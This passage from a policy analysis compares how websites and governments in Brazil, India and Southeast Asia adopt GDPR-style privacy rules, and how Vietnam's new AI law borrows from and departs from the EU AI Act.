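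*K* seems to be low. Several companies sell ready-made consent banners that sites can configure by country. One of them, OneTrust, runs a service that looks up a visitor's location, and Yu and colleagues saw sites contact it on 990 of 4,200 page visits, or almost a quarter. These lookups show that the sites already had the means to treat visitors differently by country, though not that they did so.

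Their count of banners on the 420 global sites shows what owners did with such tools.

| Where the site showed a banner | Number of sites |
|---|---|
| All ten countries | 119 |
| Exactly two countries | 72 (68 of them in Germany and Spain only) |
| Exactly three countries | 40 (39 of them in Germany, Spain and one other) |
| One country, or four to nine | 92 |
| No country | 97 |

Of the 420 sites, 204 showed a banner in some countries but not in others, which suggests that separation is not expensive. Of these, 107 showed banners in both EU countries and at most one other country, nearly as many as showed them everywhere. The other country was Brazil for ten of the 107 and India for none, which suggests that a few global companies do respond to the Brazilian law.

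Yu and colleagues interpret the 119 sites with banners everywhere as a "moderate Brussels effect", which may overstate the GDPR's influence. All ten countries have their own privacy laws, which generally require some kind of notice, so a site that shows a banner in Johannesburg may be following South African law. Yu and colleagues also counted any visible notice about data collection as a banner, even if it didn't let the visitor refuse.

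A site can also show a consent banner without blocking trackers. In Ohio, most trackers had loaded before the visitor answered, since their number rose only slightly after the visitor clicked "accept." In France, most did not load until the visitor had answered. Some companies seem to have extended the banner to visitors outside Europe, which takes little effort, but kept the blocking for Europeans. This resembles paper compliance, although loading trackers before consent is usually legal in Ohio.

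So the cost of running two versions explains little of what large sites do. Frankenreiter, who studied privacy policies, also doubts that this cost played a major role, even for the companies that gave everyone GDPR-style protection. He suggests that they wanted good publicity or a reputation for privacy, which in the decision rule means they expected a higher *p*. Peukert and colleagues add that a firm may adopt the EU's rules early because it expects a similar law at home or hopes to enter the European market later.

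Cost may matter more for small sites. Peukert and colleagues found that less popular sites made most of the changes in 2018, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. But owners of small sites may also have been more afraid of the law because they had no lawyer to explain it. Among sites the GDPR did not cover, the estimated difference between the most popular sites and the rest is too imprecise to show much.

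An AI company could just as easily check a user's location before deciding whether to ask permission to train on that person's conversations. But AI firms would probably vary their safeguards by country less often than websites do, because tracking earns money from every visitor, while turning off a safety filter in India may save a company only a little computing time.

### Each country's own popular sites

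Most evidence about global .com sites concerns large companies, many of them American. How they treat visitors in Mumbai shows what Indians receive, but very little about Indian firms. Yu and colleagues therefore made a second list for every country except the United States, containing the 525 most popular sites with that country's web address, such as .br, .in or .za. The address is still only a rough guide to who runs a site, since a multinational can register a .br address and an Indian firm can use .com.

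Brazil's local sites often show banners but also track visitors heavily. Only Spain and Germany had a larger share of local sites with a banner, which fits Brazil's GDPR-style law and its regulator's guidance that continuing to browse does not count as consent. Yet more than 90% of the Brazilian sites connected to at least one tracker even though the crawler had not consented to anything. They also made more tracker connections on average than global sites visited from Brazil. The Brazilian sites without a banner made 47% fewer tracker connections than those with one, so a Brazilian who took banners as a sign of privacy would often choose the site that tracks more.

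Some of those connections may be lawful, because a site can contact a tracker and signal that the visitor has not agreed, leaving the tracker to discard the data. The crawl data don't show whether this happened. However, the Brazilian regulator has given firms little reason to worry about whether the connections are lawful. Its sanctions have mostly concerned data breaches, and the first ones were mainly against public bodies.

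In South Africa, too, more than 90% of local sites connected to a tracker. Between 37% and 46% of global sites visited from South Africa showed a banner, and the share of local sites that did was close to that. The country's privacy law is more than a decade old, but Yu and colleagues found no major enforcement over consent.

Indian sites had far fewer consent banners than the global sites that Indians visit. Across India, Australia, Canada, Singapore and South Korea, an average of 39.7% of global sites showed banners, compared with 14.2% of local sites. Excluding South Korea, the local average was about 17%. India's 2023 law requires a "clear affirmative action" for consent, but enforcement had not yet begun. Indian sites also made fewer tracker connections on average than the global sites, so their lack of banners does not mean that they tracked visitors the most.

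South Korea is a rich country with an opt-in law, yet it has the same gap between rule and practice. Only 1.8% of its local sites had a banner, while 75.9% connected to at least one tracker, though its regulator has fined Meta about $15 million over consent and other violations. Korean sites may ask for consent when people register, which a crawler that opens only the front page would miss, but that consent would not cover trackers that load before registration.

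None of this shows whether exporting to Europe changed local firms. Yu and colleagues visited each country's list of sites only from that country, so they could not see whether a .in site treats a German visitor better than an Indian one. Prasad and colleagues visited sites from both Europe and India, but only four of the sites they sorted by server location were in India. Two of the four showed a banner to Europeans and one showed it to visitors in Mumbai, a difference of one site. Three of the 16 sites with servers in China showed a banner, and the share was the same for visitors everywhere. Prasad and colleagues suggest that these sites apply China's own privacy law globally, but three websites are weak evidence for that.

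A proper test would compare Indian firms that have European customers with similar firms that have none, and look at the pages each group shows to Indians. Neither crawl recorded which firms sell in Europe.

Yu and colleagues think that enforcement at home matters more than the text of the law. Germany, which has some of the EU's most active regulators, had the least tracking on its local sites, with 0.9 connections per site against 4.2 on the global sites visited from there. Ten countries are too few to separate enforcement from other causes, such as the size of the advertising market or older habits. *The Empire Strikes Back (at Your Privacy)* (2026), which studied government websites in 61 countries, found trackers in 2025 on roughly 80% to 95% of government sites in Singapore, Australia and Bangladesh, but only about 6% to 12% in Germany, France and China. Foreign customers cannot put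 commercial pressure on the owners of these sites, so the differences suggest that older habits matter.

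## Copied data protection laws in Southeast Asia and what firms do

A government can copy a foreign rule into its own law so that protection at home no longer depends on what exporters choose to do. Several members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have passed laws modelled on the GDPR, and researchers have begun to check how websites, apps and public offices there treat personal data.

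### Whether borrowed law works

Legal scholars disagree about how well a rule works when one country copies it from another. Watson (1974) argued in *Legal Transplants* that societies have borrowed most of their law from one another, so most law operates in a society very different from the one that first made it. On this view, European wording in a Thai law is normal and no reason to expect the law to fail.

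Legrand, in *A Impossibilidade de "Transplantes Jurídicos"* (the impossibility of legal transplants), answers that a country can copy the words of a law, but their meaning always changes because judges, officials and citizens read them in light of their own legal culture. Watson also accepted that a borrowed rule changes in its new country, so the two mainly disagree about how much the change matters.

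Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001) tested part of this dispute statistically in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*. They classed ten of 49 countries, including England, France and Germany, as having developed their formal legal systems largely at home. The other 39 had received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth century.

They then asked how each of the 39 countries had received its law. A country counted as receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions, or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. Japan qualified because its reformers compared French and German codes for decades and left room for local custom. Australia qualified because English settlers brought English law with them. Colombia did not qualify, because it had copied a Spanish commercial code almost blindly. Eleven countries counted as receptive and 28 did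 not.

The outcome they measured, "legality", combines five ratings of a country's institutions between 1980 and 1995. These cover the efficiency of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks of expropriation and broken contracts. Their main result, rounded, is

legality = 16.7 − 3.0*U* − 2.1*F* + 4.3*O*

where *U* is 1 for an unreceptive country, *F* is 1 for a country with French-style law, and *O* is 1 for a member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Each is otherwise 0. Unreceptive countries scored 3.0 points lower, or 70% of a standard deviation, and countries with French-style law scored 2.1 points lower, or 48%. Receptive countries did about as well as those that had developed their own law.

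Reception therefore seems to matter more than origin, though the gap between the two effects is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The gap was wider with ratings from 1997 and 1998. A more serious problem is that reception overlaps heavily with wealth. Of the 28 unreceptive countries, 24 were outside the OECD, while 18 of the other 21 were inside it. Only seven countries broke this pattern, which is very few for separating the effect of a badly received law from other differences between poor and rich countries.

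Berkowitz and colleagues classed Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand as unreceptive, and did not include Vietnam. Indonesia and the Philippines were in the bottom fifth for legality. But Singapore's courts and civil service are among the most effective in the world, so a country that received foreign law poorly in the nineteenth century can still develop effective institutions.

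The study also measured whole legal systems, not single statutes, so its numbers cannot be used to predict how a data protection law will fare. Its explanation applies better to a single law, which works when people understand it well enough to use it and when judges and officials have the skill and motive to apply it. In early twentieth-century China, many businesses called themselves limited liability companies but remained unincorporated family firms, because the imported form did not match how they raised money. Similarly, a website may display a consent banner and track its visitors anyway.

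### What a country can gain by copying the GDPR

The GDPR restricts sending personal data out of the EU, which gives other countries a reason to copy it. Data can leave most easily under an adequacy decision, in which the EU declares that a country protects personal data well enough for firms to send it there freely. According to the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* page, the Commission proposes the decision, a board of European privacy regulators gives an opinion, and representatives of the member states must approve it. Le, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Global norms and regional innovation*, explain that the country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The Commission also considers enforcement, the rule of law and whether the regulator is independent.

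No ASEAN member is on the list of 16 adequate jurisdictions that the law firm Conesa Legal published after Brazil joined in January 2026. The list includes Japan, South Korea, Argentina and Uruguay. Brazil's inclusion shows that a large middle-income country can qualify. But the Commission judges a country's laws and institutions, so a country can qualify even if its popular websites track users heavily, as Brazil's do.

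Firms in countries without an adequacy decision usually rely on standard contractual clauses, which are Commission-approved terms that the European sender and the foreign recipient both sign. The EU's Court of Justice made these clauses harder to use in its 2020 *Schrems II* ruling. It struck down an adequacy arrangement for American companies because US surveillance law gave the authorities too much access to Europeans' data. It also held that firms using the clauses must check whether the destination country's law undermines them. Le and colleagues point out that this is a problem for ASEAN states with broad security laws. The GDPR has exceptions, such as a person's explicit consent to a risky transfer, but these are too narrow for routine business.

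The choice of route matters to customers in the recipient's own country. Suppose a call centre in Manila handles complaints for a Dutch airline and a Philippine bank. The clauses it signs with the airline cover only the passengers' records, so it can protect those to the European standard without changing how it treats the bank's records. An adequacy decision, in contrast, depends on law that applies to the whole country. No ASEAN member has one, so exporters there rely on contract clauses, which do less for local customers.

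ASEAN has written its own model clauses. Liu, Sengstschmid and Ge (2023), in *Facilitating Data Flows Across ASEAN*, report that these set a fairly low standard and did not yet work with the EU's clauses. A company that had signed the ASEAN clauses with its Thai and Malaysian partners would still have needed the EU clauses for a German client.

Governments had other reasons to follow the European model. *EU Personal Data Protection Standards Beyond Its Borders* (Gomes, 2024), a master's thesis on Laos, Singapore and Thailand, concludes that competition for trade and learning from a working model did more to spread the GDPR than shared values did. Le and colleagues put more weight on trade agreements, especially the EU's agreement with Vietnam, which they say commits both sides to a high level of data protection. But Liu and colleagues cite research finding that none of the data clauses in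 the EU's trade agreements were binding as of 2022. They also coded the region's agreements and found that Singapore and Australia were the main promoters of free data flows, so the EU was one influence among several.

These studies explain the laws by governments' aims, and do not show exporters lobbying for them in the way Bradford describes. A government that copies a law to win trade has a reason to make the text look European, but enforcing it against thousands of small domestic firms is a separate decision and costs much more.

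### What six countries took and what they changed

Three of the region's main data protection laws are older than the GDPR. Malaysia passed its law in 2010, and Singapore and the Philippines passed theirs in 2012, using principles from the OECD and from APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. Singapore and Malaysia later passed amendments that moved their laws closer to the GDPR. Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam wrote theirs when the GDPR was already available as a model.

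All six laws rely heavily on consent and give people rights over their data, such as seeing and correcting it. Singapore and Malaysia added a right to data portability, which lets customers take their data to a competitor. Le and colleagues' comparison shows that the laws differ more in who enforces them and where data may be sent.

| Country | Main law | Who enforces it | Condition for sending data abroad | Duty to store data at home |
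|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 2019, fully in force in 2022 | One committee for policy, another for enforcement | Approved country, or safeguards such as EU or ASEAN clauses | No general duty |
| Indonesia | 2022 | Communications ministry, until a new authority takes over | Equivalent protection, or safeguards | Public bodies and their partners |
| Vietnam | 2025, following a 2023 decree | Ministry of Public Security | None in advance; firm files an assessment within 60 days | In the 2018 cybersecurity law; a 2025 draft dropped it |
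| Malaysia | 2010, amended in 2024 | Commissioner answerable to a ministry | Firm's own assessment, reviewed at least every three years | Some government data |
| Philippines | 2012 | National Privacy Commission, with fixed terms | Safeguards | None in the main law |
| Singapore (high-income) | 2012, amended in 2020–21 | Commission answerable to a ministry | Equivalent protection, or an APEC certificate | No general duty |

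The GDPR requires regulators to be independent so that they can investigate the government as well as companies. The Philippines comes closest, since its commissioners are protected from removal, although their agency is attached to a government department. Vietnam's regulator is a cybersecurity department in the ministry that runs the police, so it seems unlikely to pursue complaints against that ministry vigorously. Le and colleagues think ministries can regulate effectively where courts and fair procedures limit their discretion, but they acknowledge the worry that privacy will come second to national security.

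Some governments exempted themselves from their data protection laws. Malaysia's law covers banks but exempts the federal and state governments, so a Malaysian cannot use it against a government office that misuses her records. Singapore's law does not cover public agencies, which follow separate rules.

Data localisation rules, which require firms to store data within the country, also depart from the GDPR. The GDPR lets data leave the EU as long as it stays protected, but Indonesia requires public bodies and their partners to store and process data inside the country. This gives the government easier access to the data and creates demand for Indonesian data centres. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that localisation rules could raise small firms' computing costs by 30% to 60%.

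The same legal wording can serve different purposes in different countries. Under the GDPR, a firm writes an impact assessment mainly for its own use before it does something risky with personal data. In Vietnam, firms file their assessments with the Ministry of Public Security, which can use them to decide whom to inspect. Vietnam's law also gives citizens six duties alongside their rights, including protecting their own data and supplying accurate information when they consent. Le and colleagues defend these duties as suited to Vietnam's constitution, which ties rights to responsibilities. But a company that loses a customer's data might try to argue that the customer had failed in her duty to protect it.

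Indonesia has used adequacy as a concession in trade talks. In a trade agreement of 19 February 2026, it promised to recognise the United States as having adequate data protection, according to *Indonesia's PDP Law Updates* (2026), a summary by the law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners. The promise has no effect in Indonesia until it is ratified, and the firm expects the data protection law to require a formal assessment that a trade treaty cannot replace. The EU does not fully separate trade and privacy either. Its adequacy decision on Brazil was part of a broader free trade partnership, according to Duball's *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement*.

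Berkowitz and colleagues would count adaptation in a law's favour, because it suggests that someone considered local conditions. Vietnam's 60-day rule may be an example, since a start-up can begin using a foreign cloud service without waiting for permission. But a government can adapt a law to suit itself, by exempting its own offices or putting the police in charge. Their 2001 study recorded whether a country had adapted its imported law, but not who gained from the changes.

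### AI in Vietnam's data law

Vietnam's 2025 law was the only one of the six with rules written for AI, in Article 30. Systems that use AI to process personal data must have suitable security and control who can access the data. Firms must classify this processing by risk and apply matching safeguards. The article also forbids AI processing that threatens national security or public order, or that harms a person's life, health, honour, dignity or property.

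Article 30 contains no risk levels and no criteria for assigning them, although its risk rule looks European. A bank in Hanoi that uses AI to score loan applications could not tell from the article whether its system is high-risk or what it must do if it is. The ban is also broad, because a Vietnamese official could apply "public order" to many things, whereas the AI Act lists particular prohibited practices.

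The largest omission is a rule on automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Le and colleagues found no equivalent in Vietnam's data law. If the Hanoi bank's model rejects an applicant, this law does not require the bank to tell her that the decision was automated, explain it or let a person review it. She can ask to see and correct her data, but that helps only if the data were wrong.

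Indonesia's data protection law has no article on AI, but Article 10 lets people object to decisions based solely on automated processing. Singapore's framework recommends explanations and human review, but it is voluntary. A copied data protection rule can therefore protect people from an AI system better than a rule written specifically for AI.

A Vietnamese company that scores loan applicants in both Germany and Vietnam would have to follow Article 22 of the GDPR for applicants in Germany, but Vietnam's data law would let it automatically refuse applicants at home.

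Le and colleagues saw an advantage in putting AI and personal data under one law and one regulator. But they noted that another law, on the digital technology industry, gave the science ministry oversight of AI systems, with no procedure for dividing cases between the two ministries. Vietnam has since passed a separate AI law.

### Indonesian websites and apps

*A Cross-Platform Assessment of Personal Data Protection Compliance among Electronic System Providers* (Rindy and Wibowo, 2026) examines the websites and mobile apps of 20 providers registered with Indonesia's communications ministry. It grades each pass or fail on six points: consent, privacy notices, encryption, disclosure of data, malicious code, and access to data on the user's device.

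| Check | Websites that passed | Apps that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 15% (3 of 20) | 20% (4 of 20) |
| Privacy notice | 40% (8 of 20) | 20% (4 of 20) |

In contrast, every provider passed the checks on encryption, malicious code and device data. Rindy and Wibowo therefore rated 90% of the websites and 80% of the apps "moderate". The label is generous because a provider can make up for missing consent with encryption. Encryption keeps a thief from reading data on its way to the company, but it doesn't let a customer keep the data from the company itself, as consent does.

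Twenty providers is a small sample. Even if it were random, 3 passes out of 20 would be consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Registered providers are also probably more careful than firms that never registered. The study looked only at what users see on the screen, so a provider with a good notice could still sell its customers' records.

Even so, the data protection law alone does not explain why the technical results differ so much from the rest, since it requires consent as well as security. More likely, the difference arises because other companies check the technical points automatically. Browsers warn visitors away from unencrypted sites. Apple and Google screen the apps in their stores for malicious code, and their phones ask the user before an app can read contacts or location. An Indonesian developer who skips these steps may lose users the same day, but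 no browser or app store reliably checks whether a consent form meets Indonesian law.

Rindy and Wibowo did not test this explanation, but if it is right, foreign standards reached ordinary Indonesian firms through the platforms they depend on, not through the copied statute. The AI equivalent would be a large model developer refusing service to an app that breaks its safety rules, which could affect a firm in Surabaya even if it has no customers in Europe.

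### Identity numbers on Thai government sites

Thailand's data protection law follows the GDPR closely and has been fully in force since June 2022. *Analysis of Personal Data Exposure in Thailand* (Sivakorn, Malaivongs and Rujiratanapat, 2026) tested how well organisations there protect the 13-digit national identity number, which Thais use to open bank accounts, apply for jobs and claim welfare benefits.

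The team built a program that queried the major search engines and extracted more than 1.2 million different identity numbers from the results, or about one for every 55 people in the country. Some appeared next to addresses, contact details, or information about a person's health or disability. The last digit of each number is calculated from the other twelve, so a criminal who collects long strings of digits can automatically discard most that are not real identity numbers.

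Most of the exposed numbers were on government websites, particularly those of local offices. Only domestic law and supervision can require better practice there, as with the trackers on government sites elsewhere.

A search engine finds documents that anyone can open, and public offices probably post more lists of named people than companies do, so the search results do not show that companies are more careful than the state. Company records tend to leak in other ways. Sivakorn and colleagues mention 5 million loyalty programme records exposed in 2024, and bank employees who sold customers' data.

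The number shows that nearly four years after the law took full effect, many public offices had still not done the basic work of finding and removing such documents. It doesn't measure what the law has achieved, because there is no matching count from before 2022 and some of the documents may have been online for years.

### Fines, courts and Indonesia's missing regulator

Maximum fines differ widely by country. Thailand's law caps an administrative fine at 5 million baht, or about $141,000, however large the company. Indonesia's law allows fines of up to 2% of annual revenue. Singapore raised its maximum to S$1 million or 10% of annual turnover.

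The calculation used earlier for certificates, which compares the expected loss with the cost of the work, also applies to these fines. Suppose a company has revenue of $50 million and would spend $60,000 a year on proper consent and record-keeping. In Thailand, a single maximum fine would justify that cost only if the yearly chance of receiving it were at least about 43%. In Indonesia, the maximum would be $1 million, so a 6% chance would be enough. But the higher maximum makes no difference if no authority exists to impose the fine.

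Indonesia's data protection law of October 2022 called for an authority, but the government did not publish a draft regulation to create one until the end of February 2026. In March the draft was awaiting the president's approval, according to Assegaf Hamzah & Partners. Under the draft, the agency would sit outside the ministries. The president would appoint its head, and it would report to the president through the communications ministry. The ministry would not direct the agency's work, but the agency would start with the ministry's staff. It would be more independent than Vietnam's regulator, though less so than the GDPR calls for.

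Privacy Laws & Business' *International Report December 2026* (2026) includes an article on an Indonesian implementing regulation that strengthens data privacy. Such a regulation can fill in details the law left open, like the size of fines for particular breaches. It does not by itself mean that the authority has begun inspections.

Indonesian courts have been more active than the regulator. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners counted at least 23 criminal cases, 7 civil cases and 6 constitutional rulings involving the data protection law by March 2026. In three of the criminal cases from 2025, one defendant used other people's identities to open Telegram accounts and sell one-time passwords, another broke into government systems and sold employees' data, and a third misused personal data to reactivate a dormant account. The judges in two of these cases relied mainly on an older law on electronic transactions.

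These cases punish fraud and theft, so they give an ordinary company little reason to fix its consent form. A civil case filed in January 2026 is closer to everyday business practice. Three former contract workers sued over credit checks that they say were run without their consent, and the suit also includes several complaints about their employment. The court had not ruled by March. If the workers win, employers across Indonesia will have a reason to get consent before running credit checks, whatever the authority does.

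The best-known data protection fines in Thailand and Singapore followed leaks. In August 2024 Thailand fined an online retailer 7 million baht for several failures, including weak security and not reporting a breach in time. Singapore fined a public healthcare group and its technology supplier a total of S$1 million in 2019, after hackers stole the records of 1.5 million patients. Leaks have victims and make the news, so a regulator with few staff can find them easily, while a website that never asked for consent may go unnoticed for years. This may be another reason why Indonesian providers did so much better on security than on consent, although these cases come from other countries.

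Le and colleagues report that Vietnam's government judged its first attempt, the 2023 decree, not effective enough because citizens could not exercise their new rights in practice. The decree mentioned rights to complain, sue and claim damages but created no procedure for using them. This is close to what Berkowitz and colleagues' theory predicts for a law that people have no practical way to use. The 2025 law was partly a response to this failure.

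### Firms with European customers and firms without

Le and colleagues write that firms with European partners often adopt GDPR-style measures even where their own country does not require them. This would be direct evidence of extension if true, but they base it on a 2019 article by two American law professors, not on measurements of Southeast Asian firms. They also argue that cloud and AI systems cannot easily separate European data from other data. This obstacle is probably weaker than they suggest, since many websites easily distinguish European visitors from others.

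Neither the Indonesian nor the Thai study sorted organisations by whether they had customers in the EU, so they do not test the central question of whether exporting changes how a firm treats people at home. The low average among the 20 Indonesian providers could have occurred whether a few exporters extended strong protections to people at home or none did.

A study could use Rindy and Wibowo's checklist to test whether selling to Europe improves firms' data protection practices in Indonesia. If 15% of firms without European customers passed the consent check and 40% of exporters did, the study would need about 50 firms in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Exporters tend to be larger and employ more lawyers, so the groups should be similar in size and line of business. It would be better still to check the same firms' Indonesian pages before and after they sign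 their first European contract. If the pages improved only after the contract, and those of similar firms without one did not improve over the same period, the improvement would be hard to attribute to Indonesian law.

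## Vietnam's AI law and the limits of copying the EU AI Act

Vietnam's data protection law required firms to classify their AI by risk but didn't define the risk levels. A separate AI law now does. The National Assembly passed it on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. In *Vietnam's first standalone AI Law*, Le and Do, two lawyers in Hanoi, call it "a clear manifestation of the Brussels effect". That fairly describes the text, which borrows heavily from the EU AI Act, but it doesn't establish whether exporters played a role. The comments that companies filed on the drafts partly answer that question.

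### Three risk levels

*Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VGP, 2026), the government's English translation, defines a high-risk system as one that can significantly harm people's lives, health or lawful rights, the public interest, or national security. A medium-risk system is one that could confuse or manipulate people because they do not realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. All other systems are low-risk.

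The EU also bans some uses of AI outright, and Vietnam nearly copied this structure. The draft that the science minister presented on 21 November 2025 had a fourth level, "unacceptable", according to VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings*. The law that passed 19 days later replaced this level with a list of prohibited acts, as the law firm Baker McKenzie points out.

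The EU AI Act mostly bans particular kinds of system, while Vietnam's law mostly bans harmful purposes, such as deceiving people intentionally and systematically, exploiting children or the elderly, or spreading fake content that could seriously harm public order. For example, the EU bans camera systems that read pupils' emotions in class, except for medical or safety reasons. Vietnam treats the analysis of learners' emotional data as high-risk and lets the supplier assess its own system.

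Vietnam's duties for providers of high-risk systems closely follow the EU's. Providers must manage risks, maintain data quality, keep technical files and logs, and design systems so that a human can oversee them and step in. But the Vietnamese wording is looser. Providers must ensure data quality only "within technical capacity", and they need to keep files only to the extent that assessment and inspection require. Vietnamese inspectors also cannot demand source code, though the EU Act allows this in limited circumstances.

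| Matter | EU AI Act | Vietnam's AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in data | High-risk providers must check for it | Fairness is a general principle, with no specific check |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Separate duty for high-risk systems | General responsibility for safety, security and reliability |
| Ordinary chatbots | Provider makes sure users know it is AI | The same, plus a risk file and notice to the ministry |
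| Reporting serious incidents | High-risk systems, usually within 15 days | All systems, within 72 hours if urgent and five working days if not |
| Foreign providers of high-risk systems | Authorised representative in the EU | A contact point; a representative or commercial presence only where certification is compulsory |
| High-risk systems already in use | Mostly exempt until their design changes significantly | Must comply by a fixed date in 2027 |

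Vietnam's law is stricter than the EU AI Act about chatbots, incidents and old systems, and laxer about bias and foreign providers, so it is not simply a weaker copy. Its exemption for defence and security may also be wider in practice. The EU exempts national security but regulates most police uses of AI. In Vietnam, the police belong to the Ministry of Public Security, and the translated law does not define the limits of "security".

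### The high-risk list

Firms can't easily tell which systems a definition as broad as "significant harm" covers, so the law has the prime minister issue a list of high-risk systems. The list was published on 30 June 2026 and took effect on 15 August. It contains 46 systems, which the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners sorts into six sectors in *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026).

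| Sector | Systems listed | Outside certification compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | 0 |
| Ethnic and religious affairs | 7 | 4 |
| Education | 3 | 0 |
| Healthcare | 2 | 1 |
| Banking | 2 | 0 |
| Judicial proceedings | 1 | 1 |

The last column comes from the full text in LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). For the other 40 systems, the provider may assess its own compliance or hire an approved body to do it. The EU also lets most providers of stand-alone systems assess themselves, but Vietnam's choice of which systems need outside certification is stranger. A program that stops welfare payments on suspicion of fraud needs an outside certificate, but one that clears aircraft to land without a controller's approval does not. Perhaps the drafters expected aviation regulators to check such equipment anyway.

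Of the 46 systems, 25 concern aircraft or airports, including the allocation of boarding gates. The EU Act leaves aviation products largely to separate aviation law. Hiring is one of the EU's main high-risk uses but does not appear on Vietnam's list. The Bangalore firm's program for ranking job applicants would face the full set of duties in Germany from December 2027 but none of the high-risk duties in Vietnam.

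Most entries also apply only if the system acts without a human's approval. An AI system that decides on loans is high-risk if no credit officer independently approves its decisions and the loan reaches a threshold set by the central bank. The EU Act covers the scoring of individual borrowers whatever the loan size, even when a bank employee makes the final decision.

The two laws thus treat human review in almost opposite ways. In the EU, a sensitive use makes a system high-risk, and human oversight is one of the resulting duties, whereas in Vietnam adding a human reviewer can take the system off the high-risk list. Vietnam's AI law therefore gives the Hanoi bank from the previous section a reason to have a person review its model's recommendations, which the data protection law did not. But an officer given 400 applications in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each and will probably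 accept whatever the model recommends. The bank would still have no high-risk duty to test the model. Small loans, which poorer borrowers take, fall outside the list even without a reviewer.

### What applies by December 2026

The government issued the main implementing rules, Decree 142, on 30 April 2026, and they took effect the next day. The decree explains how to classify a system, what to put in the file and how to report incidents. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) describes notification as a self-declaration. The provider submits its classification through a national online portal and automatically receives a code for the system. The decree exempts many internal and office tools. It also accepts equivalent international documentation, so a firm need not write everything twice.

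However, the portal had not opened by 5 June 2026, and the ministry had announced no other formal way to submit, so a company launching a chatbot that month had to notify without a clear way to do so. Tilleke & Gibbins also said that guidance on assessment methods was still to come and that the decree had not settled how the local-presence rules apply to services sold from abroad. In practice, the stricter version of those rules can affect few foreign companies, because most of the six systems that need a certificate are tools for Vietnamese officials. A foreign maker of surgical robots is the most likely exception.

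The law gave systems already in use before 1 March 2026 a grace period of 12 months, or 18 months in health, education and finance. The decision that contains the high-risk list then set these deadlines for the systems on it:

| When the listed system went into operation | Deadline for full compliance |
|---|---|
| Before 15 August 2026, in health, education or finance | 1 September 2027 |
| Before 15 August 2026, in any other field | 1 March 2027 |
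| Within six months after 15 August 2026 | 1 March 2027 |

As of December 2026, no listed system has reached its assessment deadline. Neither the government's texts nor the law firms' summaries name a firm that has already had a system assessed, which would be well ahead of schedule. It is too early to say whether the law has changed what any company does.

Because the EU postponed its deadlines, Vietnam's deadlines for the systems on its list now come first. Vietnamese firms will therefore have to comply without the European technical standards that were supposed to explain the requirements. This reverses the sequence in Bradford's theory, in which exporters already know how to comply when their government copies the rule.

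### Who asked for the law

Vietnam wrote the law quickly. In mid-2025 it had passed a law on the digital technology industry that included a short framework for AI, and according to Le and Do, the government had drafted a replacement for that framework within three months. Public consultation on the new draft closed on 20 October, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law*, and the Assembly voted seven weeks later. The older AI provisions took effect on 1 January 2026 and lasted two months.

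Officials gave domestic reasons for the law. At a workshop on 15 October 2025, the lawmaker Tran Van Khai pointed to Resolution 57, a Communist Party Politburo policy that aims to make Vietnam one of the region's leaders in AI. He said the country needed a legal framework that controlled risks and promoted innovation, according to the national chamber of commerce, which helped organise the event (VCCI, 2025). In its report on the vote, *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VietnamPlus, 2025), the state news agency said the safeguards for high-risk systems drew on the EU and South Korea, and compared the measures to promote AI with Japan's. The drafters seem to have looked for models, and the EU's was the most complete one available. In *Vietnam's AI law now in force*, the lawyers Aw, Pham and O'Leary (2026) likewise see European influence on the law's concepts and a domestic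 interest in more state oversight and control over data.

FPT Software is one of Vietnam's largest software exporters, with customers in Europe, Japan and the United States, so if exporters had pushed for the AI law, it should have been among them. Its chief adviser on responsible AI, Trần (2025), did support regulation in *Ý kiến đóng góp về dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (comments on the draft AI law), arguing that a country just starting to use AI had a chance to build it to high standards from the beginning. But Trần also warned that self-classification could add considerably to the burden on firms that supply many AI systems worldwide, and that applying something like the EU AI Act at once was usually a challenge even for highly developed countries. Trần never said that the law would help Vietnamese firms sell to Europe, or that exporters' domestic rivals should have to meet the standard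 exporters already met.

Trần's requests were mostly for a more workable law:

- a transition of, for example, 12 to 18 months for existing systems;
- freedom to hire an outside assessor, Vietnamese or foreign;
- a simple notification before launch instead of a licence;
- duties for the developers who build a system, as well as for the companies that sell or use it.

The final law includes the first two, and the third for most systems. Its grace periods are exactly 12 and 18 months, but this does not prove that FPT secured them, since other firms also wanted time. The company got little on the last point, because the main high-risk duties still fall on providers and deployers. Trần also objected that the draft placed no limits or checks on importing AI systems, and called this a risk to the domestic market. This complaint is closer to what Bradford describes, but import limits or checks would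 have hindered foreign competitors rather than the Vietnamese firms that had never exported.

FPT might not have lobbied as the theory predicts, because the EU's high-risk duties did not yet apply in October 2025. The company had not paid the full cost of meeting them, so it had no such cost to impose on other firms.

Other businesses also asked for flexibility. Dau Anh Tuan of VCCI wanted fewer administrative barriers for small firms, and *Vietnam's AI law* (Song Hà, 2025) quotes him as warning that "Legal rigidity will stifle creativity." The only business group that clearly wanted a broader law was EuroCham, the European chamber of commerce in Vietnam. The October draft, *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), exempted companies' internal research and testing that was not intended for the market. EuroCham (2025) said this could leave a gap, and the final law dropped the exemption. EuroCham's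 members include companies that will have to follow the AI Act in Europe anyway, so they may have had less to lose from a similar law in Vietnam. But EuroCham was commenting on a draft that already had a European structure.

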